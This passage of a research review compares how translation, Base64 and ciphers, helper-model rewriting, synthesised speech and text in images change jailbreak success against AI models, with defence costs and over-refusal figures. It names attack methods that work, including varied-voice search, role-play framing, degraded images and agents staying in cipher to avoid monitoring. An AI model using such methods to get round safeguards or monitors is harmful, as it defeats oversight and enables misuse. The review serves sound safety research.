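With a perfect translator, a harmful request would succeed as often as if a native speaker had written it. If the model's safeguards and fluency are as good in that language as in English, that rate is the English rate, and improving the translator moves the result towards it. In Marx and Dunaiski's automated conversations, attempts succeeded 72.7% of the time in English and 45.7% in isiXhosa, so a better translator would probably have raised the isiXhosa rate. For plain single requests, which most well-trained models refuse in English, a better translator should make refusal more likely.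 The Korean and Hindi results fit this, if the damaged requests were still harmful.

This also limits how much a better translator can add to the overall danger. An attacker who knows English had no reason to translate those conversations, since English worked best in the automated tests. Better translation would mainly help people who don't write English well. It gives everyone else an advantage only where a model's safeguards are weaker in another language than in English, as they were for GPT-4 in Zulu in 2023 and still were for some open models in the 2026 retest.

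### How fast translators have improved

Google Translate supported 133 languages before June 2024, according to Digital Trends' *Google Translate just got its biggest update ever*. That month Google added 110 more, about a quarter of them from Africa, and by April 2026 it put the total at almost 250. The service also moved to a new Gemini model in December 2025, according to Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost*, so tests from before and after that month used different translators under the same name.

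Meta's NLLB-200, a free translation model from 2022, covered 200 languages. Alastruey and colleagues describe its successor, which covers more than 1,600. They used passages from the Bible to estimate the quality of translation into English for 1,560 languages. The successor conveyed the core meaning of most sentences in 440 languages, compared with 221 for NLLB-200, but both met a stricter standard of good quality in only about 130.

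Quality has improved much less than coverage for languages that already had a decent translator. *AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on summaries of scientific papers in six African languages. Its main metric was a version of COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. From English into isiZulu, nearly all the progress had come by 2022, when Meta released NLLB. Meta's older M2M100 scored 43.9, NLLB scored 66.0, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given ten examples to imitate, scored 66.2.

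| Measure | NLLB (2022) | Newer system (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages into English, chrF++ | 32.1 | 38.7 | Alastruey and colleagues |
| English into low-resource languages, chrF++ | 24.6 | 30.8 | Alastruey and colleagues |
| English into high-resource languages, chrF++ | 62.9 | 60.7 | Alastruey and colleagues |
| English into isiZulu, COMET | 66.0 | 66.2 | Abdulmumin and colleagues |
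| isiZulu into English, COMET | 67.8 | 68.7 | Abdulmumin and colleagues |

General-purpose open models have improved faster, but from a low base. In *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026), Qwen3-8B averages 20.6 chrF++ on African languages and the newer Qwen3.5-9B averages 36.7. A small version of NLLB still scores higher than both, at 45.7. Google Translate's quality also varies widely between languages. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) reports scores of 75.8 for Swahili, 70.3 for Kinyarwanda, 31.5 for Twi and 21.1 for Yoruba.

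Running costs have also fallen. *AfriNLLB* (2026) describes a smaller version of NLLB that translates from English into Afrikaans about two and a half times as fast as the original, and slightly better. On the same machine, that cuts the cost per word by about 60%. This matters little for misuse, because translating a short request was already very cheap in 2023.

The fastest progress is therefore in languages that had no usable translator before, and an old model is unlikely to know those well. For example, Google Translate added Wolof in 2024, but Llama 3.1 8B scores only 9 chrF++ when translating into it. The model may read Wolof better than it writes it, and an attacker could ask for the answer in English. Even so, the model's understanding of Wolof probably now limits an attacker who writes in it more than the translator does.

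## Encoders: when the tool cannot improve and when it can

An encoder such as Base64 makes no errors for a newer version to fix, whereas a newer translator may garble a request less than an older one. Base64 is a standard way of writing computer data as plain text, common in email attachments. It replaces every three bytes with four characters from a fixed table, and reversing the process recovers the original exactly. Encoders like this are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output.

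An encoder already preserves text perfectly, and encoding software is free and instant. Better Base64 software therefore cannot make a fixed model easier to misuse, either by encoding requests more accurately or by giving an attacker more attempts. An attack's success depends on whether the model can read the encoded text, whether its safeguards let the request through, and whether it makes mistakes if it answers in the same encoding. People can still invent new encodings or find better ways to use old ones, but these new methods can appear without any change in the software.

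Over the years, new models became better at decoding. In 2023, Wei and colleagues used Base64, which GPT-4 could read and GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 could read it too, and gave harmful answers to 38% of their requests. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) found a similar difference between the two OpenAI models with two classic ciphers. Human checkers rated none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies as natural and relevant, compared with 86% and 94% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 55% and 73% of crime-related requests in these ciphers. The prompts included examples of unsafe answers, but the same examples in plain English led to unsafe answers only 1% of the time.

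In 2025, models still differed widely in how well they could encode and decode Base64 without running code. The forum post *base64bench* tested many models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 did clearly best. A model that can run code hardly needs this skill, since ordinary software can do the decoding. A developer who connects an old model to a code tool could therefore make it better at reading encoded requests without changing its weights.

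### How much worse the answers get

A model that can read an encoded request may still answer it badly. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* measured this on five multiple-choice science tests, mostly in biology, with harmless questions. Of its 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, and the researchers could apply all 28 without a language model's help. They tried each one with ten styles of prompting and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They defined the loss as

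relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it).

The table gives the average loss across all 28 jailbreaks, calculated from the accuracies in the paper. The first column covers all five tests and the others cover three of them.

| Model | All five tests | Graduate-level science | Biology knowledge | Cloning problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 39% | 33% | 31% |
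| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24% | 27% | 14% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 24% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12% | 18% | 7% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 17% | 6% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 8% | 6% | 2% | 25% |

The relative loss on cloning grew in the last figure even though the jailbroken model got better at the task. With maximum thinking, Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 63% to 73% under the jailbreaks, but it rose more without them, from 76% to 97%. For misuse, the accuracy under the jailbreak matters more than the loss. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five tests.

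The losses from ciphers alone are probably larger than the table suggests. The averages include nine other jailbreaks, such as role-play, most of which barely lower the stronger models' scores. Multiple-choice tests also hide some of the damage, because a model that can't read a four-option question still guesses correctly a quarter of the time. With some prompting styles, the researchers sent the answer options in plain text after the model had reasoned about the encoded question, whereas someone asking for a dangerous procedure would have no options to send.

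Much of the loss seems to come from failed decoding. In transcripts from three models on the graduate-level science test, decoding success and accuracy had a correlation of 0.793. In a simple linear model, decoding success would account for about 63% of the variation in accuracy. Some of this may reflect general ability, since a stronger model tends to be better at both decoding and science. But Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, which is more direct evidence that decoding matters.

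Decoding a request doesn't guarantee a good answer, though. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In related experiments, Guo and colleagues taught models to work through maths problems in cipher. Writing out their reasoning helped the models only when the cipher was very simple, even though they could translate some harder ciphers into English.

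This could matter a lot for agents, models that carry out long tasks by using tools. In a preliminary test, Anthropic's researchers gave encoded biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. At first, the agent decoded its instructions once and did the rest of the work in plain text, where a monitoring program could have caught it. The researchers then pushed it to stay in cipher throughout. Across nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, its scores fell by an average of 40%, compared with 8–15% for the same model on single questions. The agent also reverted to plain text in a quarter to nearly three quarters of its turns. An attacker with a better setup might see a smaller drop in performance.

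All of these results come from asking one company's models harmless questions. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current classifiers, so a small loss of quality doesn't mean an attack works. The researchers still recommend that developers not rely on poor answers for safety, which seems right given the trend in the table.

*The Jailbreak Tax* had found no such trend in 2025. It made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checked whether the answers were correct. For most jailbreaks, the loss of accuracy was about as large for Llama 3.1 405B as for the 8B version, which is about a fiftieth the size.

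The two papers may disagree because they mostly tested different methods. *The Jailbreak Tax* included no ciphers, and its largest losses, up to 92% on maths, came from methods in which a helper model rewrote the question. A stronger target model can decode a cipher that a weaker one can't, but if a helper has changed the question, even a perfect target will answer the wrong question.

### When a helper model rewrites the request

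A helper model can improve, unlike Base64, which is a fixed encoding. A stronger helper might find a form of the question that the safeguards accept more often, and might also distort the question less.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, compared helper models with mechanical encoding, using harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They had GPT-4.1 Mini reformulate the requests, and separately applied fixed rules that left the original wording mostly intact. Reformulated requests succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for mechanically encoded requests and 10.0% for plain ones.

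These averages cover different sets of models, because the researchers tested reformulated and plain requests on eight models but mechanical encodings on only four. The contrast is larger among those four.

| | Reformulated by a helper | Mechanically encoded | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 46.3% (eight models) | 11.0% (four models) | 10.0% (eight models) |
| Same four models | 56.2% | 11.0% | 8.0% |

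A second test set gave similar results: 55.9%, 8.8% and 7.1%.

The average for mechanical encoding combines opposite effects on different models. Encoding roughly doubled the success rate against GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B, but cut it from 10.7% to 1.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude was much safer than the others against mechanical encoding, yet 55% of the reformulated requests succeeded against it, about the same share as against the other models.

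Reformulated requests succeeded 24% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5, compared with 56% against the older GPT-4o mini. Google's models showed no similar improvement, with 62% for Gemini 3 Flash and 59% for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The companies have since replaced all of these models as their flagships, so the percentages are weak evidence about the latest models.

The experiment also doesn't show how much a better helper would add. It used only one helper, which rewrote each request without seeing the target's reply. Panfilov and colleagues, by contrast, varied the helper's quality. We can't attribute the whole gap to the rewriting either, because the reformulated requests differed from the mechanical ones in length, complexity and formatting, and came with different instructions to the target.

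An automated judge decided which answers counted as successes, which may have inflated the rates. The same three researchers later co-wrote *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, in which a yes-or-no jailbreak judge flagged 61–70% of answers to plain, harmless requests. The paper concludes that none of the attack success rates its team had measured so far were fit to report, but it doesn't specify whether that includes the 46.3%.

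The low rate for plain requests suggests that the judge in the earlier study did not flag everything, and the contrast is probably too large to come from judging error alone. But an answer to a reformulated request can be long and cooperative but not very useful. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, two helper-based methods got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the maths questions it would normally refuse, while the methods tested on that model cut its accuracy by up to 26%. An attacker needs a correct answer, and the 46.3% reliably measures only whether the model answered.

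### Why encoded tests need harmless requests

Most tests of encoded attacks send only harmful requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues reviewed eleven papers on attacks that change a request's form and found only one that also reported how often models rejected harmless requests in the same form. In 2023, Wei and colleagues had included just one harmless question as a control, to check whether the model could still answer.

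To catch models that refuse anything disguised, Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured what they call the harm gap:

harm gap = refusal rate for harmful requests − refusal rate for harmless requests.

They sent four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, each in plain text and with disguised characters.

| Model | Harmful refused, plain → disguised | Harmless refused, plain → disguised | Harm gap, plain → disguised (points) |
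|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% → 99% | 10% → 99% | 82 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% → 91% | 11% → 30% | 81 → 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% → 93% | 16% → 48% | 79 → 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% → 91% | 1% → 63% | 37 → 28 |

If a test used only the disguised harmful requests, Llama would rank as the safest of the four, despite its harm gap of zero, and the disguise would appear to make Mistral much safer. The models could decode most of the disguised text, and they decoded the harmless requests about as well as the harmful ones, so an inability to read the text doesn't fully explain these refusals.

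Attacks like these usually come with a message telling the model that the text is encoded, and that message can lower the harm gap even when the text isn't disguised. With the message around plain text, Llama's harm gap fell from 83 points to 16. Qwen's fell only from 82 to 80, and dropped to 55 only when the characters were disguised as well. Comparing only plain and encoded requests would have made the encoding look responsible for Llama's behaviour, when most of the change came from the message.

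Testing with harmless requests can also show progress that testing with harmful ones alone would miss. The developers of Tülu 3 published copies of the model from three successive stages of its training. From the first stage to the last, the refusal rate for disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a small drop that could be chance. But the harm gap on disguised requests grew from 20 points to 46, because the model refused fewer harmless ones. The gap on plain-text requests grew by about as much, from 55 points to 80, so the gap on disguised requests remained roughly 35 points smaller.

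These models are small, and most of the results come from a single encoding. With a second encoding, the harm gap was still 18 points for Llama and 77 for Qwen, so the size of the effect depends on both the model and the encoding. But the case for including harmless requests doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues take no position on whether a model should refuse all disguised text. Few people have an innocent reason to send such text, but Base64 is an exception because programmers use it routinely. Invent with Python (2026), a programming site, quotes a help page in which Anthropic warns that Base64 strings can set off the safety filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The long codes that programmers use to identify versions of their software can also set off the filters.

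A developer who accepts that cost can block a familiar encoder fairly reliably, because its output always has the same recognisable form. This doesn't work against helper models, which can rephrase a request in ordinary words, differently each time.

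## Speech synthesis and models that listen

People can use a speech synthesiser, which reads text aloud, to put a typed request to an AI model that accepts sound. Unlike Base64 software, synthesisers are still becoming more natural, faster and easier to control. More natural speech has barely changed how often a fixed model gives harmful answers. Speed and control matter more because they let an attacker try many voices.

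### How a spoken request reaches a model

In many voice systems, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording and an ordinary language model answers the transcript. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on speech models, notes that this design remains common because it works with existing text models. The language model receives only words, so the speaker's accent or mood can affect its answer only by causing transcription errors. The model's refusal training applies to the transcript as it would to typed text.

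An audio language model processes speech without a transcript. A speech encoder turns the recording into lists of numbers, and another component converts them into a form the language model can process alongside text. Tone, accent and background noise can therefore reach the model. In one harmless logic puzzle from *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), playing the question 1.2 times faster changed a model's answer from "no" to "yes".

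Some audio models still behave much like two-stage systems. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared several audio models with two-stage systems built on the same language models. When Ultravox and its two-stage counterpart both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed with its counterpart less closely, even on tasks where only the words mattered.

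Developers usually build an audio model by adding an encoder to a language model that already has refusal training. If speech and text with the same meaning produce similar activations, refusals should carry over to speech, but so should the text model's weaknesses, as *The Alignment Curse* (2026) argues. If the activations differ, the model may understand a spoken request without refusing it, which is another case of mismatched generalisation.

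*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 audio models on 246 harmful requests. The average attack success rate was 17.0% for written requests and 21.5% for spoken ones, but individual models varied widely. LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to 9.6% of written requests and 58.9% of spoken ones. Its activations for harmful and harmless requests formed a single cluster in speech but were separate in text. Qwen2-Audio's activations for harmful and harmless speech were separate, and its attack success rates were nearly equal, at 6.9% for text and 7.3% for speech.

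Spirit LM looked much safer in speech (27.2%) than in writing (56.1%), which Peng and colleagues attribute to its poor understanding of speech. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) checks whether a model understood a recording before scoring its answer, so that a failure to understand isn't counted as safety.

### Four synthesisers and six human speakers

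Peng and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the one most relevant here. They kept the models and requests the same and changed only the voice, using four synthesisers and recordings by six people.

| Source of the speech | Attack success rate, average of 12 models |
|---|---|
| Google Text-to-Speech | 22.1% |
| F5-TTS | 22.0% |
| MMS-TTS | 21.9% |
| SpeechT5 | 22.8% |
| Human speakers | 21.5% |

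Each synthesiser's figure is based on 2,952 answers, so chance could easily produce differences of about a percentage point. The Google figure is also slightly uncertain because the paper gives two different rates for one model, GLM-4-Voice. With the lower rate, Google's average would be 21.5%, the same as the human speakers' average.

A human recording, which is a reasonable stand-in for a perfect synthesiser, worked no better than the synthesised voices, so better synthesis would add essentially nothing to the success of short, plain requests to these models. Because the paper doesn't score how good each synthesiser sounds, it can't show how success changes with each step in quality.

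The likely reason is that synthesisers already pronounce such requests clearly. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, ran 40 English clips from a recent synthesiser through a speech recogniser. The average word error rate was 2.3%, so fidelity, in the four-factor chain, was already close to its maximum. Longer requests might leave more room for improvement, as they seem to for translation.

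Changing the style of a voice has small effects on average, but larger ones on some models. When the voice had a British accent instead of an American one, the attack success rate rose from 27.2% to 39.8% against Spirit LM and fell from 38.6% to 19.1% against SALMONN. The average across 12 models was 22.1% with either accent.

*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports a similar pattern for emotion. The open model Typhoon-audio failed to refuse 78% to 84% of spoken requests, depending on the speaker's emotion, compared with 56% of written ones. Switching from text to speech mattered far more than the emotion in the voice. Still, an attacker who can easily vary the voice can try several emotions without knowing in advance which will work.

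### What twenty attempts add

Feng and colleagues tested this kind of search in May 2026. They used Qwen3-TTS, a free speech synthesiser, to record 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Ten open audio models with 3 to 30 billion parameters received only the recordings. A language model judged the answers, and its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators.

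The table gives averages over the ten models. In the first four rows, each request got one attempt. In the next two rows, each request got 20 attempts, and a single harmful answer counted as success. The last two columns show results with a defence added.

| Form of the request | No defence | Input guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly spoken | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Standard jailbreak wording | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
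| Narrative framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Mixed with harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| One recording, 20 edited versions | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| 20 voices and speaking styles | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Average of the six rows | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Benign refusal rate | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

Narrative framing, in which a helper model rewrites the request as role-play, succeeded 37.6% of the time with one attempt. The higher figure for varied voices, 45.8%, doesn't show that an unusual voice is more persuasive than a plain one, because twenty independent attempts with a 3% chance each would succeed at least once about 46% of the time. The typical varied voice may therefore have worked less often than plain speech, which succeeded 7.1% of the time.

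The attacker still needed to vary the voice. Feng and colleagues set the models to choose the most likely next word every time, so replaying the same recording should have produced the same answer. Each new voice gave the attacker another chance, and cheaper speech synthesis lets an attacker afford more attempts.

The number of attempts can't be the whole explanation, because 20 edited versions of a single recording succeeded only 22.3% of the time. The varied clips also differed in language. Only 283 of the 2,000 were in English, and Google's translation service supplied the text for the rest. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of translation from those of speech synthesis.

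Peng and colleagues' results suggest that switching languages could help an attacker find a model's weak spots. In all nine other languages they tried, the average success rate for a single attempt was lower than in English, but Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 27.2% of requests in Portuguese and only 7.3% in English. Repeating the test with 20 English voices would show how much the voices add by themselves.

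Results also varied widely among the ten models. Qwen3-Omni gave no harmful answers to plainly spoken requests, but it gave harmful answers to 24% of requests with varied voices. For Voxtral Small, the rates were 19% and 66%. MOSS-Audio-4B gave harmful answers to only 12% of requests with varied voices, but it also refused 56% of harmless requests. Narrative framing even lowered Audio Flamingo 3's rate of harmful answers, from 22% to 5%.

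None of the ten was a commercial model, but Peng and colleagues tested two that were. GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave harmful answers to 3.3% and 5.7% of plainly spoken requests. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about the latest voice assistants.

### Where the time goes

Feng and colleagues also timed each stage, in seconds per request.

| Stage | Plain speech | Narrative framing | 20 edited versions | 20 voices |
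|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the text | – | 1.1 | – | – |
| Synthesis | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 43.5 |
| Editing the audio | – | – | 33.2 | – |
| Target model | 2.3 | 5.5 | 18.0 | 24.1 |
| Judging the answer | 0.7 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Total | 3.3 | 11.9 | 58.5 | 74.8 |

Faster synthesis reduces only the time spent on synthesis. If synthesis took no time, trying 20 voices would take 31.4 seconds instead of 74.8, or 58% less. Narrative framing would take 7.8 seconds instead of 11.9. Better helper models could shorten the rewriting, and a faster classifier could shorten the judging. The target model's time depends on its hardware and how its operator runs it, so transformation tools can't reduce it.

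With free synthesis, an attacker could try about 48 voices in the time that 20 take now. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that success against many models rises with the number of varied attempts, *N*, roughly as

−log(attack success rate) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. The first of the 20 clips used the plain voice, so there are two points to fit, 7.1% at one attempt and 45.8% at 20. The resulting curve gives about 58% at 48 attempts. Two points can't test whether the curve is right, and an average over ten models may not follow it, so this is only a rough estimate. It suggests that free synthesis would add about 12 points for the same total time.

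Even then, an attacker in a hurry would have little reason to search through voices, because narrative framing works nearly as often and would take a quarter of the time needed to try 20 voices.

These timings depend heavily on the setup. Feng and colleagues synthesised plain requests in batches of 64, varied voices in batches of 24 and rewritten requests in batches of 16. Larger batches usually lower the time per clip, so the different batch sizes probably explain part of the gap between 0.3 seconds for a plain clip and about 2.2 seconds for a varied one. An attacker might save some of that time by using the same software more efficiently.

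### Faster and more controllable synthesisers

The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (January 2026) describes the synthesiser used in this test, a new model that covers ten languages and can create a voice from a written description. It starts producing sound in as little as 97 milliseconds and generates ten seconds of speech in about three seconds. Anyone can download it, so users pay only for computing.

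Another synthesiser with the Qwen name followed in July. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles 16 languages and follows written instructions about emotion, accent and speaking rate. The system also accepts markers that change the delivery of a single word or phrase. On July 16 it ranked first on a public leaderboard where listeners compare voices without knowing which system made them, but its lead over the runner-up was within the margin of error.

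That leaderboard measures which voice people prefer. Peng and colleagues' comparison gives little reason to expect a preferred voice to get more harmful answers. The wider choice of languages and styles matters more for misuse, because it gives an attacker more distinct versions of a request to try. *StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports higher success rates when software chooses a speaking style to suit each request, though its method also rewrites the words.

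Speech synthesis may already be almost fast enough that further gains in speed hardly matter. According to *SARA* (2026), a study of fake-speech detection, the Kokoro synthesiser makes 10,000 clips in about 832 seconds on one A100, a data-centre chip, or about 0.08 seconds per clip. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, all 10,000 clips would cost about 46 cents.

At Kokoro's speed, synthesising 20 clips would take less than two seconds, and Feng and colleagues' whole search would take about 33 seconds. An attacker could therefore get nearly all the benefit of instant synthesis today, if a fast synthesiser offered enough variety. Feng and colleagues used a slower consumer chip, so hardware accounts for some of the difference in speed.

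Some newer synthesisers can also be less useful to an attacker because they are language models with refusal training and often refuse to read out harmful text, as *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) describes. Conventional synthesisers read out any text, so these refusals are a weak barrier while free conventional ones remain available.

### Two defences and what they cost

Feng and colleagues tried two defences. The first, VoiceShield, is an input classifier for recordings. The second is a written instruction telling the model to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer harmless ones normally.

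The guard cut average attack success from 24.5% to 16.5%, and the instruction cut it to 6.4%. Excluding plainly spoken requests, attack success fell from 28.0% to 19.0% with the guard and to 7.7% with the instruction. The share of harmless requests refused rose from 17.1% to 30.7% with the guard and to 46.1% with the instruction. Both defences added between 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points of these refusals for each point of average attack success they removed.

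Against varied voices, however, the instruction lowered success by 36.0 points, while the guard lowered it by only 1.7. The guard may have done poorly because most of the clips were not in English. It can also fail by missing just one of the 20 clips.

The instruction's effect on benign refusals varied widely between models. For MiDashengLM, it raised the benign refusal rate only from 5% to 14%, while average success fell from 32.0% to 10.7%. For Voxtral Small, it raised the benign refusal rate from 1% to 51%.

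A filter that checks the model's written answer doesn't process the voice, so a better synthesiser doesn't directly help an attack get past it. When Peng and colleagues applied such a filter, Llama Guard 3, the attack success rate for plainly spoken requests fell from 21.5% to 0.4%, with little loss of usefulness. The filter was much less effective against stronger attacks, and the average success rate across all their tests fell only from 53.7% to 35.7%.

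Feng and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests only in English, in a neutral, middle-aged male voice. A defence could score well on that test and still make the model refuse harmless requests from people who have strong accents or speak other languages. Testing harmless requests in the same 20 voices would show whether this happens.

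## Text inside images and the software that reads it

Many AI models accept images, so a person can send a request as a picture of text instead of typing it. The software that draws the letters, like Base64 software, has little room to improve. It is also fast. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) produced 50 such images in 1.2 seconds. Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which converts text in an image back into characters that a computer can process, is still improving.

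Text recognition matters in three places. The target model has to read the image, but this ability is part of its weights and doesn't change in a fixed model. A developer can run recognition software on each image before the model sees it and pass the extracted text to a classifier. If the model answers with an image, an attacker can use the same software to turn the answer back into text. Better recognition software can therefore help the developer filter requests or the attacker extract answers, but it can't help the model understand a harmful request.

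### FigStep and the first filters

Gong and colleagues tested 500 harmful questions on six open models that accept images. They reworded the questions and put them into pictures. With five attempts per question, 82.5% got at least one harmful answer, compared with 44.8% for the original questions typed as text. One model, CogVLM, often misunderstood typed questions, which exaggerates the gap. Without it, the rates are 81.6% and 52.1%.

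On a subset of 50 questions and three models, the large increase appeared only when the questions were both reworded and shown as images. The reworded questions succeeded 88% of the time as images and 30% as text, while the original questions succeeded 10% of the time as images and 20% as text.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes a defence that runs images through an OCR tool and scores the extracted text with the company's moderation system. In OpenAI's tests, the model and its refusal system together refused every request in a set of screenshots. With ten attempts per question, FigStep still succeeded on 34% of questions against GPT-4V. That is far below its rate against the open models, but the filter may not account for the whole gap, because GPT-4V also differed from those models in other ways.

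Gong and colleagues also built their own filter, and its weak part was the classifier. EasyOCR, a free recognition program, read the text successfully 89% of the time, but one classifier flagged only 40% of the extracted text and another only 30%. Perfect text recognition would have raised the share of images flagged by only about three to five percentage points.

### The same requests as text and as images

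In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) sent 1,000 harmful prompts to four models, both as typed text and as black text on a white image. They used twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels, then rotated, blurred, recoloured or added noise to the 20-pixel versions. The prompts already contained jailbreaks. The researchers had turned off the hosting service's guardrails, so the results mostly reflect the models' own refusal training.

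| Model | Typed text | Image, best font size | Image, smallest font | Image, heavy blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 23.9% | 25.2% |

Turning the prompts into images made them much less effective against GPT-4o and Claude, somewhat less effective against Mistral, and about equally effective against Qwen. Small differences mean little, because Qwen's rate was 48.2% in the first test of plain 20-pixel images and 43.4% in the second.

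About three fifths of GPT-4o's gap between text and images comes from 229 prompts, less than a quarter of the total. An optimisation program had added a string of characters to each of these prompts, chosen to get past refusals. They worked on GPT-4o 76.4% of the time as text and 4.9% as images, probably because such strings depend on the exact input the model receives, and a picture of the same characters is a different input. Polished English jailbreaks similarly became less effective in Korean. For Claude, the 229 prompts account for only about two fifths of the gap. The success rate of ordinary jailbreak prompts on Claude also halved, from 42.8% as text to 21.0% as images.

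Rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the attack success rate against Claude and Mistral but didn't change it against GPT-4o. Attacks using very small text failed mostly because the models couldn't read it. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) examined 50 failed attempts against GPT-4o at the smallest text size and found that the model couldn't read the text in 35 and refused 10.

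Balakrishnan and colleagues then looked for a way to predict which images would work. An embedding model converts a text or an image into a list of numbers, so that inputs with similar content get similar lists. The researchers scaled the lists for each prompt and its image to length one and measured the distance between them,

*d* = √(2 − 2 cos *θ*),

where *θ* is the angle between the two lists. With an embedding model called JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 at the smallest font size to 1.090 at the largest, or from about 78 degrees to 66. Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation between distance and attack success was between −0.71 and −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the target. Images that were closer to their text succeeded more often.

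Legibility seems to explain most of the relationship between distance and success. Without the two smallest font sizes, JinaCLIP's correlations are −0.57 for Qwen, −0.13 for Mistral, +0.21 for GPT-4o and +0.80 for Claude. The distance separates readable images from unreadable ones, but it doesn't reliably predict success among the readable ones.

### Images that are hard to read

Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, found that poor image quality can make an attack much more successful. They reworded 770 harmful requests as role-play and showed them as images to ten models at nine levels of sharpness. The attack failed when the text was unreadable and worked about as often as typed text when the image was sharp. It worked much more often at levels in between, where the models could still read most of the text. The table gives the attack's success rate on each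 model at the level where that model was most vulnerable.

| Model | Typed text | Degraded image | Characters the model read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 42.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 32.5% | 84.9% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 17.3% | 47.1% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 31.4% | 67.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| Average of all ten models | 30.9% | 60.6% | 91.9% |

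Much of the attacks' success depended on the role-play wording. Without it, degraded images succeeded 11.7% of the time against Qwen3-VL and 9.2% against Doubao, while typed requests never succeeded against either.

Song and colleagues call their explanation "cognitive overload". They propose that the harder the text is to decipher, the less a model does to check whether the request is harmful. To test this, they trained probes to recognise harmful typed requests from a model's activations. On sharp images the probes detected harm in the early layers, but on degraded images they detected it only in later ones, perhaps too late to trigger a refusal. The degraded images were also smaller, which gives a model less input to process, so the researchers padded them to the size of the sharp ones. The attack's success rate against Qwen3-VL stayed at 69.4%, so image size is an unlikely cause.

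They also told the models to transcribe the text, judge whether it was harmful, and only then respond. Attack success against Qwen3-VL fell from about 67% to 4%, and three models tested on 300 harmless document tasks refused none of them. The instruction roughly doubled the length of the answers. It also included a safety check, so the drop doesn't show that transcribing the text first helped.

The two 2026 studies got opposite results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Requests in images succeeded less often than typed requests in Balakrishnan and colleagues' study, but far more often in Song and colleagues'. Differences between the prompts probably explain much of this, because Claude refused all of Song and colleagues' typed requests but fewer than 54% of Balakrishnan and colleagues'. Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested few barely legible images, which is where Song and colleagues found the problem.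 In Balakrishnan and colleagues' study, image requests succeeded most often at one of the smaller readable font sizes, which fits Song and colleagues' pattern, but the increase was only a few points.

None of these models is a current flagship. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did well in FAR.AI's tests, including on text shown as images.

### What the filter can see

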